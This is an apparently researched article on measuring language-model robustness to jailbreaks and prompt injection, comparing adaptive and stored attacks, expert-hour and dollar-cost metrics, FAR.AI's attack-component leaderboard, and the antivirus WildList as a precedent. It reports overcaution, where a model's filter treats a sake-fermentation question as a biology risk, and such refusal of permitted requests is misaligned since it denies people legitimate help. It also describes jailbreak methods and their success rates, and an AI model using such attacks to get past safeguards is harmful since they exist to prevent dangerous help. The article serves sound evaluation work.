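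For each defence, the team chose the attackers it thought most likely to succeed. Some were search programs, one was a language model that learned from its own successes and failures, and some were people, more than 500 of whom entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes. All of them revised their attacks based on how the defended system responded. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that the scoring program had not counted failures as successes.

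The clearest comparison uses AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent encounters injections while carrying out everyday tasks. The team measured how often AgentDojo's stored attack template worked, then gave a search program up to 800 queries per scenario to find a better attack. In the table, Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections, and PIGuard is a filter that screens what the agent reads.

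| System | Stored template | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% |

If Llama and Meta SecAlign were successive releases of one product, the score would fall 30 points when measured with the stored template and 4 points with the adaptive search. The extra training taught the model to resist attacks like the template but did little against an attacker who could try other attacks.

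A stored attack can also hide an improvement. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so it could not show any benefit from adding PIGuard, while the adaptive search fell from 75% to 49%. (The filter was expensive in another way. GPT-5 Mini completed 72% of its ordinary tasks without it and 54% with it.)

Some of the gap between the two columns comes from the number of tries, since an attacker with 800 queries has an advantage over one with a single template, even without adapting. But the search usually needed far fewer than 800. Against Llama and Gemini without added defences, half of its successes came within 14 queries.

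Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken rather than how hard it was to break. They therefore assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable between defences because the tests differed. Their results are a strong reason to distrust a low score on stored attacks. They are a less useful model for measuring trends, because when most systems score between 90% and 100%, the test is saturated at the top of the scale and real progress barely shows.

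### A standard attack for image classifiers

The same problem arose earlier with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers have proposed many defences over the past decade. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that later tests broke most of the ad hoc defences, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out.

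One response was to standardise the attacker. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning. RobustBench, a leaderboard from the same year, uses AutoAttack to compare defences under the same limits on how much an attack may change a picture. Unlike a library of stored pictures, AutoAttack computes new changes for each classifier. But its procedure is fixed, so a defence can do well against it and still fail against an attack designed for that defence. When someone finds such an attack, RobustBench lowers the defence's score.

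Scores can only fall, because a successful attack proves a weakness but a failed one doesn't prove that no better attack exists. Lowering a score makes it more accurate, but it can distort comparisons over time. Researchers have had years to look for stronger attacks on an old defence and perhaps only weeks for a new one, so the new one may look better partly because it has been studied less. The distortion would be reversed if researchers concentrated on whichever new defence scored highest.

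Language models have no standard attacker as good as those for image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks could generally break any undefended image classifier completely, which gave researchers a way to check that an attack was working. Automated attacks on language models typically succeed well below 100% of the time even without a defence, so a low ASR may mean only that the attacker was weak.

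People can still do better than programs, though it depends on the person. The contest and the search program had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the program succeeded in 69%. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the program.

### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Results for three Anthropic models show how much a trend can depend on the choice of attacker. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests. The first version, from June 2026, covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the revised version adds the later Fable 5.1.

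| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Static obfuscation means disguising a request in a fixed way, for example by encoding it. Franco made almost 47,000 such attempts on each of the first two models, and hardly any succeeded. A library of these attacks would be close to saturated, and an evaluator who used only that library would conclude that both models were almost impossible to jailbreak.

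The percentages may overstate the gap between static attacks and tree search, because Franco counted each of the six static attempts per request separately but counted a whole tree search, with its many prompts, as one attempt. Even if all 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 were on different requests, static attacks would have worked on only 1.0% of requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search. Tree search therefore succeeded at least eight times as often, but not necessarily fifty times as often.

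The combined rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled with Fable 5.1, a point release. Franco concludes that robustness does not always improve from one version to the next. About two thirds of the additional jailbreaks came from one-shot persuasion, in which an attacker model writes one new version of the request without seeing how the target responds. Most of the decline in robustness therefore appeared without attacks that adapted to the target.

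The attacks on Fable 5.1 also came from a different attacker model. The one used on the other two models was no longer the strongest available by the time Franco tested Fable 5.1, so Franco used a newer one. In tree search, the model that scored each step changed as well. Some of the rise from 2.72% to 8.19% may therefore come from better attacks.

Franco gives reasons to think that this is not the whole explanation. The two attacker models are similar in size and closely related. A stronger attacker should not lower the success rate, yet tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. This is good evidence that the two Fable models really differ.

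A weaker argument is that a better attacker should help about equally with every kind of attack, whereas the rise was much larger for persuasion than for tree search. However, persuasion gives the attacker only one chance, so the quality of its writing may matter more there than in tree search, which can recover from a bad first prompt. Franco says rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but has not done it. This would be easy for persuasion, because the prompts don't depend on the target and Franco could send the same ones to Fable 5.

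The trend also depends on the mix of requests and the judges' voting rule. On cybersecurity, the combined rate fell from 9.2% for Opus 4.8 to 0.3% for Fable 5 and was 1.2% for Fable 5.1. But on psychological manipulation, it reached 45.6% for Fable 5.1, the highest figure for any model and subcategory. If two votes out of five were enough, instead of the four that Franco requires, Opus 4.8 would be slightly worse than Fable 5.1, at 9.9% against 9.8%.

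### Refusing more often and resisting better

A model can lower its ASR by responding less often or by giving fewer harmful responses when it does respond. Franco separates the two by leaving out every attempt that drew an empty response. (A refusal in words still counts as a response.)

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew a response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
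| Tree search, responses only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, responses only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Under tree search, Fable 5 gave harmful help about as often as Opus 4.8 when it responded at all, so most of its advantage came from not responding. Under persuasion, Fable 5 gave harmful help much less often than both other models even when it responded, so it did resist those attacks better.

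The same figures help explain the rise with Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 had responded to tree search only as often as Fable 5 did, its ASR would have been about 6.2% instead of 8.75%, removing roughly two thirds of the increase over Fable 5's 5.02%. For persuasion, the same adjustment gives about 5.8% instead of 7.63%, still far above Fable 5's 0.42%.

These adjusted rates also have a selection problem, because each model responded to a different set of prompts. Fable 5 may have given no response mainly to obviously malicious prompts. The rest would then be better disguised, and the 9.7% would make the model look weaker than it is on a typical prompt. It could also have given no response to the most dangerous requests and responded to milder ones, which would bias the figure the other way. Comparing the models only on requests both responded to would help, though in tree search the prompts would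 still differ.

The original ASR is the better measure of how often an attack produces harmful help, because an attacker gets nothing from an empty response. The adjusted rate is more relevant if the developer plans to make the model less cautious, because that may remove some of the protection. A model that returns nothing to 44% of these prompts may also be returning nothing to people with legitimate questions.

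### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. AISI has always succeeded, so a success rate would stay at 100% even if jailbreaks took longer to find.

The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours that Davies described also appears in the AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It comes from comparing two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. The jailbreaks worked about equally well, so accepting a weaker result on one system does not explain the roughly fortyfold difference.

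However, the testers broke the first system with a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak. The 10 minutes do not include the time someone else spent discovering the known weakness. If the first developer had patched it, the testers might have needed hours there too. The first system was certainly easier to break, since anyone could have used the same weakness, but the fortyfold figure partly reflects the difference between the time needed to reuse an attack and the time needed to invent one. Knowledge of earlier attacks therefore affects even a test that has no formal library.

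Two systems are also too few to establish a trend for models in general. The AI Security Institute warns that progress can look fast or slow depending on which systems and kinds of misuse an evaluator measures. Davies says that among the latest models, some take about 30 minutes and others about five hours. An evaluator who picked a weakly protected model one year and a well-protected one the next could report a tenfold improvement even if every developer's safeguards had stayed the same.

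The 2026 results concern cybersecurity, so they don't extend the series. In April, OpenAI reported that the institute had needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. In July, OpenAI reported that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. The six-hour figure doesn't mean safeguards got worse, because the earlier seven-hour figure was for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

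Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 is also difficult. The GPT-5.6 testers could read the conversation-monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they could immediately see how the filters classified each attempt. Real attackers have none of this access, and OpenAI does not mention it in its account of the GPT-5.5 test. If the GPT-5.5 testers had less help in April, similar times could hide a real improvement.

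The GPT-5.6 card also includes an example of how a fixed attack and a fresh one can produce different results on the same system. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, an attacker could complete 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test. After OpenAI added further protections, the figure for that jailbreak fell to 0%. OpenAI also worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

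### When the attackers improve too

Attackers learn from one test to the next. Davies says his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress, and he calls time a "pretty rough metric". OpenAI says many of its outside testers build up knowledge over successive launches.

Their tools also improve. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how members of Davies's team, when a chatbot refuses a request, have a program send it thousands of prompts. An expert can try many more prompts in an hour with such a program than by typing them by hand, so hours alone no longer measure the whole effort.

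A simple example shows what this does to a trend. Suppose a team needed seven hours to break last year's model and needs seven hours for this year's. With its current skills and tools, it could have broken last year's model in one hour. Then

new model now / old model then = (new model now / old model now) × (old model now / old model then),

or 7/7 = (7/1) × (1/7) = 1. This year's model takes seven times as long to break as last year's would today, but the attackers have become seven times as fast, so the published trend is flat. A rising time can therefore understate the improvement in safeguards, and a rising ASR can exaggerate a decline. The opposite happens if the experienced testers leave or the budget shrinks.

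Human testers can't easily measure how long the old model would take to break now, because they remember how they broke it before, and the developer may have withdrawn it or changed its safeguards. An evaluator can store an automated attacker and run it again years later, but developers can then train against it, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test avoids this problem by keeping its attackers out of training, though the test also has to change as attack methods improve.

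Differences between attackers can matter even within a single contest. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people attacked the same models on the same task with and without a filter called PromptGuard. Attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without the filter and 23.8% with it, and the rate was higher with the filter on five of the six models. A filter can block an attack but should not make one more likely to work, so the most likely explanation is that the attempts came from a different mix of people, or from people who had already practised on the other version. Nasr and colleagues warn that averages from open contests combine experts with beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly.

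Leaving out failed attacks also makes strong systems look weaker than they are. If a team gives up after 40 hours, we know only that the system would have taken that team more than 40 hours to break. For example, in the scenarios where the search program succeeded within 800 queries, it needed a median of 110 queries to break GPT-5 Mini with a defence called MELON and 82 with PIGuard, which makes MELON look stronger. But the program succeeded in 71% of scenarios against MELON and only 49% against PIGuard. When all scenarios are counted, the median is therefore below 800 for MELON and above 800 for PIGuard, so PIGuard ranks as the stronger defence.

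The AI Security Institute has not yet had this problem with universal jailbreaks. If it fails to find one, it will have to report the time it spent searching as a minimum, and the next year's minimum could be higher just because the team had a larger budget. A measure in dollars, such as the one FAR.AI uses for its leaderboard, would have the same problem.

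## FAR.AI's leaderboard: sampling from a list of attack components

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. The leaderboard ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. To search for one, FAR.AI combines attack components from a list, mostly at random, instead of using a store of finished attacks. Random sampling prevents anyone from keeping only the combinations that worked on an earlier model, but people still chose which components to list.

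### From 67 components to 1,500 attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a list of 67 attack components. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can be used as attacks on their own. The others are 21 additions (such as giving the model a persona), 17 ways of transforming the text, and 6 follow-up messages sent after the model's first reply. An attack has one core strategy, any compatible additions, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. These rules allow more than 100 million combinations.

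The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer then put together another 500 from components that tend to work in practice. Each core strategy got an equal share of both sets. The red-teamer did not tailor the 500 to any particular model or domain.

The harmful requests cover five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team ran three stages separately for each model and domain.

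| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 (75%) |

An attack that passes the third stage in at least one domain counts as a universal jailbreak for that model.

### Random draws and expert choices

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
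|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert's advantage is larger in percentages than in counts, because the expert pool was half the size. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks and 6.3% of the random ones were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The models, components, requests and judge were the same, so these gaps come entirely from how the attacks were selected. If FAR.AI had used random attacks one year and expert attacks the next, Grok's rate would have risen twelvefold even if Grok had not changed.

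Grok had more universal jailbreaks than Gemini under both methods, but the gap was wider in the random pool, where it had 3.5 times as many, than in the expert pool, where it had 1.7 times as many. The weakest domains were also largely the same in both pools. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the rank correlation between the two pools' success rates is 0.93.

Random sampling also makes the components vary independently, so Timm and colleagues could estimate each one's effect by comparing the attacks that include it with those that don't. In the expert pool, the favoured components tend to appear together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

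The leaderboard accompanies the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. To meet the Standard, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found attack built from the list can reliably get dangerous help in these domains. Timm and colleagues treat failing the Standard as proof of inadequate safeguards, but they do not treat passing it as proof that a model is secure.

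Other evidence supports the top and bottom of the ranking. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports that Fable 5 entered the security company's own index at the top in August and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Part of Fable 5's lead comes from very broad filters, which blocked all of FAR.AI's plain requests, in all five domains, before the model could answer. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that Fable 5 even treated his question about how sake is fermented as a biology risk.

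### How attacks get onto the list

Timm and colleagues call their attacks a representative sample. Their random draws represent the possible combinations of the listed components reasonably well, but the components themselves were not chosen at random. The team took most of them from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and devised a few itself. It also tested its versions of the components, but does not report which models it used. If the team kept the components that worked on Grok 4.3, for example, the list could be biased against that model, as any library built from one model's failures could be.

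The team usually rewrote a public method instead of copying it, because developers patch prompts that circulate widely. The list should therefore become outdated more slowly than libraries of published prompts. Not every developer patches such prompts, though. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without changes.

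The list excludes adaptive attacks, mainly because searching against a live model is expensive. Their exclusion probably widens the measured gap between strong and weak models. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. Leaving them out therefore helps Fable 5 and Sol more than Grok, which static attacks already break. According to Gleave, someone with enough effort can still find a universal jailbreak for all of these models, as the UK AI Security Institute did for GPT-5.6.

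Drawing uniformly also weights every valid combination equally, which makes the target population unusual. There are 231 ways to choose one or two of the 21 additions and 203,490 ways to choose eight. Even if many of those are invalid, attacks with many additions vastly outnumber simple ones, so a uniform sample will include too few simple attacks to tell us much about them.

### What zero successes in 1,000 can rule out

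Suppose a share p of all combinations are universal jailbreaks for some model, and we draw 1,000 at random. The chance that none of the draws is a universal jailbreak is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Zero successes therefore give a 95% upper bound on p of about 0.3%, or roughly three divided by the number of draws. In a list of 100 million combinations, that still allows up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

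The result is still informative, because the bound is about a twentieth of Grok's 6.3% and a sixth of Gemini's 1.8%. The 300,000 also depends partly on how FAR.AI counts. Adding an optional component that is compatible with everything and does nothing would double the number of combinations, raising the 300,000 to 600,000 without making the models any easier to break.

FAR.AI gave each core strategy an equal share of the sample, so the draw was not quite uniform across combinations. If every strategy allows about the same number of valid combinations, this makes the 0.3% bound slightly safer, since the draw can't miss a strategy by chance. Otherwise the bound applies to an average that gives each strategy, rather than each combination, equal weight. The bound for a single strategy is much looser, because each strategy got about 43 attacks, and 43 failures are compatible with a success rate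 of up to 6.7%.

The first two stages of filtering make little difference. An attack with a recorded success rate of exactly 75% has just under a 3% chance of failing the first stage and about a 0.2% chance of failing the second.

The expert's 500 failed attacks against Fable 5 and Sol can't go into the same calculation, because the expert did not draw them at random. Their failure may be the more impressive result, since 77% of the same attacks were universal on Grok.

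### The judge's misses

An automated judge classified each attempt as a success or a failure. FAR.AI checked it against 600 responses its staff labelled by hand. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes.

Misses matter a great deal when an attack has to reach 75%. If these error rates apply equally to every attack, one that really works on 90% of requests would have an expected recorded rate of 0.9 × 76.4% + 0.1 × 2.3%, or 69%. It would reach the required 54 successes out of 72 only about one time in six. Finding no successful attacks would then be consistent with about six times as many jailbreaks of this strength, or 1.8 million in 100 million. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to have an expected recorded rate of 75%.

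The true effect on near-universal attacks is probably smaller, because the judge likely misses fewer successes when an attack works well. In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, even a perfect attack would reach 54 only about 8% of the time. FAR.AI recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks from the expert pool on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. At an 8% rate, that would require more than a hundred perfect attacks among the expert's 500.

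The way FAR.AI chose responses for labelling supports the same conclusion. It picked the 400 responses from Grok and Gemini so that the judge had counted about half as successes. Of the 206 that the judge had counted as failures, 58 were real successes. Most attacks in the random pool succeed far less than half the time, so the judge probably missed more than 23.6% of their real successes. It probably missed a smaller share for attacks near the 75% line.

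The judge's miss rate on Claude and GPT models is unknown. FAR.AI labelled 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the final labels included no successful jailbreaks. Its staff first marked five GPT-5.5 responses as successful, all of which the judge had missed, but a second, blind review reversed all five. That review covered only cases where the judge and the first reviewer disagreed, so it could lower the measured error rates but not raise them.

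### Dollars per universal jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are averages. FAR.AI divided its spending on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would stop at the first, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected cost up to that point. Their attacker takes combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. If it works on at least half, the attacker continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is universal. Roughly,

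expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works.

The full formula also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks. By this method, finding a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Both ranges leave out biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. These figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and list.

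The choice of method changes the order of the domains but not the order of the models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives a cost of $24 for cyber and calls it Grok's weakest domain. In the estimate for a single jailbreak, cyber costs $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok failed. The post also describes a $58 attack that got harmful information from Grok in every domain, which conflicts with the report's finding of no universal biology jailbreak.

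If no attack works, the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, Timm and colleagues use the 95% upper bound on the success rate, about three per 1,000 combinations, and report the resulting $14,200 as a minimum. They say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much, but the bound is on the average cost, and some attackers will spend less. If 0.3% of combinations work, about one attacker in four will find a working one within the first 100 tries, less than a third of the expected number.

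This dollar minimum rises with the tester's budget, as a minimum in hours of expert time does. Ten thousand draws without a success would have raised it to about $142,000 for the same model.

FAR.AI's claim that costs vary by more than a hundredfold is weaker than it looks. The report gives the same $14,200 for every model and domain without a success, including Grok 4.5 in biology, even though the formula uses each model's own price. The figure is also the same whether the attacker screens combinations on eight requests or tests every combination in full, though screening should make failures much cheaper. Without screening, Grok's costs rise to between $719 and $954 outside biology, so the $14,200 minimum for Fable 5 and Sol is 15 to 20 times Grok's cost. The real gap could be far larger, but FAR.AI's data do not establish a hundredfold difference for an attacker who doesn't screen.

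### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, two weeks before it tested Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. It also had more overall in the random pool.

Whether Grok became safer therefore depends on how much weight biology gets. In biology, the share of the expert's attacks that were universal fell by two points, from 2% to 0%. Suppose, for illustration, that it rose by an average of one point in the other four domains. If biology has weight w, the overall change in points is

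(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w.

With equal weights for the five domains, w is 0.2 and Grok 4.5 looks worse than Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 looks better if biology counts for more than a third. An evaluator worried mainly about engineered pandemics could reasonably choose such a weight, while one worried mainly about ransomware could reasonably give biology almost none.

FAR.AI's headline total avoids explicit weights by counting an attack once if it is universal in any domain, but this hides some improvements. If all ten biology jailbreaks were also universal in chemistry, blocking them in biology alone would leave the total unchanged. The 75% threshold can also exaggerate improvements, because ten attacks that fell from 76% to 74% would no longer be in the biology count despite barely weakening.

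Grok 4.5 probably did improve on biology, since a fall from ten to zero is unlikely to be chance. Gleave says developers started with biology, and that safeguards take about a year to get ready for use. Gemini's filters reflect this priority. They blocked nearly all of FAR.AI's plain biology requests before the model could answer, but almost none in other domains. A library of only biology attacks would make Grok and Gemini look much closer to Claude and GPT than they are in other domains.

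### What a second version would change

FAR.AI plans to add new models as they come out and to revise the Standard as attacks and defences change. It has good reason to make the test harder. Like Fable 5 and Sol, their predecessors Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks in either pool, so the test is saturated for these companies' models. Adding adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues have deferred to a later version, could show whether the newer models are more robust.

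Adding adaptive attacks would also make new jailbreak costs impossible to compare with earlier ones. If Fable 5's successor cost $5,000 to jailbreak on a version of the leaderboard with adaptive attacks, that would not mean it was weaker than Fable 5, whose minimum of $14,200 applies only to static attacks.

Even small changes to the list could change the results. Grok 4.5's 6.3% is an average over 23 core strategies. Adding a 24th whose combinations were universal half the time would raise it to (23 × 6.3% + 50%) / 24, or 8.1%. Adding an optional component that always made the attack fail and appeared in half the draws would instead cut the rate to about 3.2% and roughly double the average cost. Adding a domain could raise a model's total but never lower it, because an attack needs to be universal in only one domain to count.

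FAR.AI also intends to add open-weight models once it has worked out a fair standard for them. Gleave says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break one. If the standard for open-weight models differs from the current one, costs in the two parts of the leaderboard will not be comparable either.

By late September 2026, FAR.AI had not announced a second version of the Standard. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has some results for newer models. In November, it listed a 1.4% chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can't extend FAR.AI's series because Gray Swan uses different attacks and measures single attempts. A model that helps in 1.4% of attempts may have no universal jailbreaks on FAR.AI's list, or several thousand.

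## Two older security registries: the WildList and the CVE catalogue

Antivirus testers had to deal with changing collections of attacks decades before anyone tested language models. From the 1990s, many relied on the same list of viruses, the WildList. Most products came to score close to 100% on it, even as criminals moved on to other kinds of malicious software. CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, tends to mislead in the opposite direction, because its yearly count can rise when people search harder for flaws, even if software is becoming more secure.

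### How a virus got onto the WildList

In the late 1990s, researchers knew of more than 10,000 computer viruses, but most existed only in collections known as zoos. Testers used to rank antivirus products by how much of a zoo they detected. In *What Is Wild?*, Gordon points out that these rankings didn't show how well a product handled the viruses users were likely to meet. Those viruses were "in the wild", meaning they infected people's computers.

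Joe Wells, an antivirus researcher, started the WildList in 1993 to track viruses that were causing real infections. Volunteers around the world, most of them at antivirus companies, reported these viruses and sent in samples. A virus needed reports from at least two volunteers to get onto the main list. A virus reported by only one went into a supplement, which certification tests ignored. Bontchev explains in *The WildList* that the two-volunteer rule filtered out flukes and stopped a company from getting a rare virus listed just because its own product could detect it. But a virus could be widespread in one region and still stay off the main list if only one volunteer worked there.

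The list also left out most kinds of malicious software, or malware, by definition. *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) explains that it covered only self-copying programs for Microsoft's operating systems, which meant viruses, worms and a few bots. It excluded Trojan horses, which pose as something harmless and do not copy themselves, as well as spyware and booby-trapped documents. The paper cites figures from the antivirus company Panda showing that Trojans made up 83% of the malware newly discovered in the first half of 2007, and worms 8%.

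Even a virus that qualified took months to reach the tests. Researchers discovered Concept, which spread through Word documents, in July 1995, and it appeared on the WildList on September 10. Gordon notes that one certifier used a two-month-old list, so it would not have required products to detect Concept until November 10, when the virus was already spreading rapidly. The delays later got worse. The list for May 2007 came out 40 days after the month ended, and some testers waited another three months so that companies could catch up. Marx and Dessmann estimate that a sample could be five months old before anyone tested a product against it.

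Viruses left the list even more slowly. According to Virus Bulletin's *The WildList* (1995), the rule was to remove any virus that nobody had reported for over a year. In Virus Bulletin's *The WildList* (1997), the list was cumulative, and volunteers were supposed to tell Wells when they had not seen a virus for about a year and a half. Bontchev, who was a volunteer, says that hardly anyone could remember what they had not seen, so viruses stayed on the list more or less forever. Shortly before his 1999 paper, one of the list's directors went through a year of reports by hand and removed the old entries.

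### Why listed viruses were easy to detect

Users mostly reported the viruses that their antivirus software could not handle. Bontchev describes an experiment by Alan Solomon, whose company made an antivirus product. Reports of a virus called Cascade had almost stopped, and some people thought it was extinct. Solomon released a version of his product that could no longer remove Cascade, and he began receiving many reports of it again. Cascade had still been infecting computers, but users had not reported it because the software removed it for them.

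The under-reporting could be enormous. A virus called Groov.A sent a file to the server of Bontchev's company whenever it copied itself on certain versions of Windows. He concluded from these files that it had infected tens of thousands of machines. In the same period, his company received only two reports of Groov.A that included the sample the WildList required.

The WildList was therefore selected for viruses that products had failed to stop, much like a jailbreak library built from an older model's failures. However, the list's organisers shared the samples with antivirus companies, which then had weeks or months to add detection before the test. By the time of the test, the viruses had lost most of the difficulty they had when volunteers reported them. MLCommons keeps its jailbreaks secret to avoid this problem.

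The list was also short. Bontchev counted two or three hundred viruses on it, when researchers knew of more than 43,000. One major company announced that it would concentrate on the listed viruses and treat the rest as secondary. Most products scored about the same in the comparative reviews of the time, close to 100%. Bontchev called the list a "quality equalizer", similar to what AI researchers now call a saturated test.

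### The list shrank as malware grew

The WildList was a poor measure of the threat as well as of the products. Volunteers added an average of 36 viruses a month in 2005 but only 20 a month in the first five months of 2007. Meanwhile, the testing company AV-Test received 333,000 unique malware samples in 2005 and 5.49 million in 2007, according to Virus Bulletin's *Malware vs. Anti-Malware* (2008).

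The number of samples exaggerates the growth, because a criminal can turn one program into thousands of "unique" files by changing a few bytes in each. Marx and Dessmann also concede that the WildList was accurate for the malware it covered, since self-replicating programs were declining.

Their monthly data suggest another reason for the fall. An average of about 15 volunteers reported something each month in 2005, compared with about nine in early 2007, although the list named more than 80 volunteers. The number of additions per active volunteer hardly changed, from about 2.4 a month to 2.2. Perhaps fewer volunteers reported because they were seeing fewer new viruses. But volunteers also had to wait for a form and fill it in quickly, and nobody could stand in for them when they were ill or on holiday. If some gave up, the list would have shrunk even if just as many viruses were circulating.

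The list also depended heavily on a few companies. Panda Security's *WildList, Virus Bulletin 100% and other battles* counts the submissions that made it onto the main and supplemental lists from January to May 2008. Panda, Microsoft and Sophos supplied more than half of the roughly 14,600 submissions, while McAfee, one of the largest antivirus companies, supplied two. A virus that mainly hit McAfee's customers would have had trouble getting listed.

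### A pass mark of 100%

The best-known test based on the WildList was the VB100 award from Virus Bulletin, a British magazine and testing company. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures* required a product to detect everything on the latest list and raise no false alarms on a collection of clean files.

Experts disagreed about whether the WildList tests were hard to pass. *AV industry comments on anti-malware testing* (Abrams, 2007) reports on a workshop in Reykjavik where Myles Jordan of Microsoft said that the industry clung to the WildList because the tests were easy. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin asked why, in that case, every review included products that missed some of the samples. The results of one 2008 test support his point, as eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products failed to earn the award.

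Both could be right, because when a single miss means failure, tiny differences in detection can decide which products pass. The April 2008 WildList had 678 samples. If a product has an independent 99.9% chance of detecting each one, its chance of detecting them all is 0.999^678, or about 51%, so nearly half of such products would fail despite an expected score of 99.9%. AV-Comparatives' *The "undead" WildList* adds that a product could also fail because of a false alarm, a temporary bug or a tester's mistake. The award therefore did separate products, but often because of a single file, and it gave no information about how they handled Trojans.

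Panda's post quotes the journalist Larry Seltzer, who complained that the 2008 list still included two Windows 95 viruses and that an advanced product could lose its award by missing one of them.

In June 2008, Trend Micro announced it would withdraw from VB100. Its technology chief for malware, Raimund Genes, told The Register (*Trend withdraws from 'irrelevant' VB100 anti-virus test*, 2008) that the test ran without an internet connection and measured only pattern matching, the recognition of known files. By then, products also blocked programs that behaved suspiciously. Genes said companies had to keep old virus signatures in their databases just to do well on VB100, which slowed their products. In the same article, Andreas Marx of AV-Test said his company received more new samples in an hour than the whole WildList contained.

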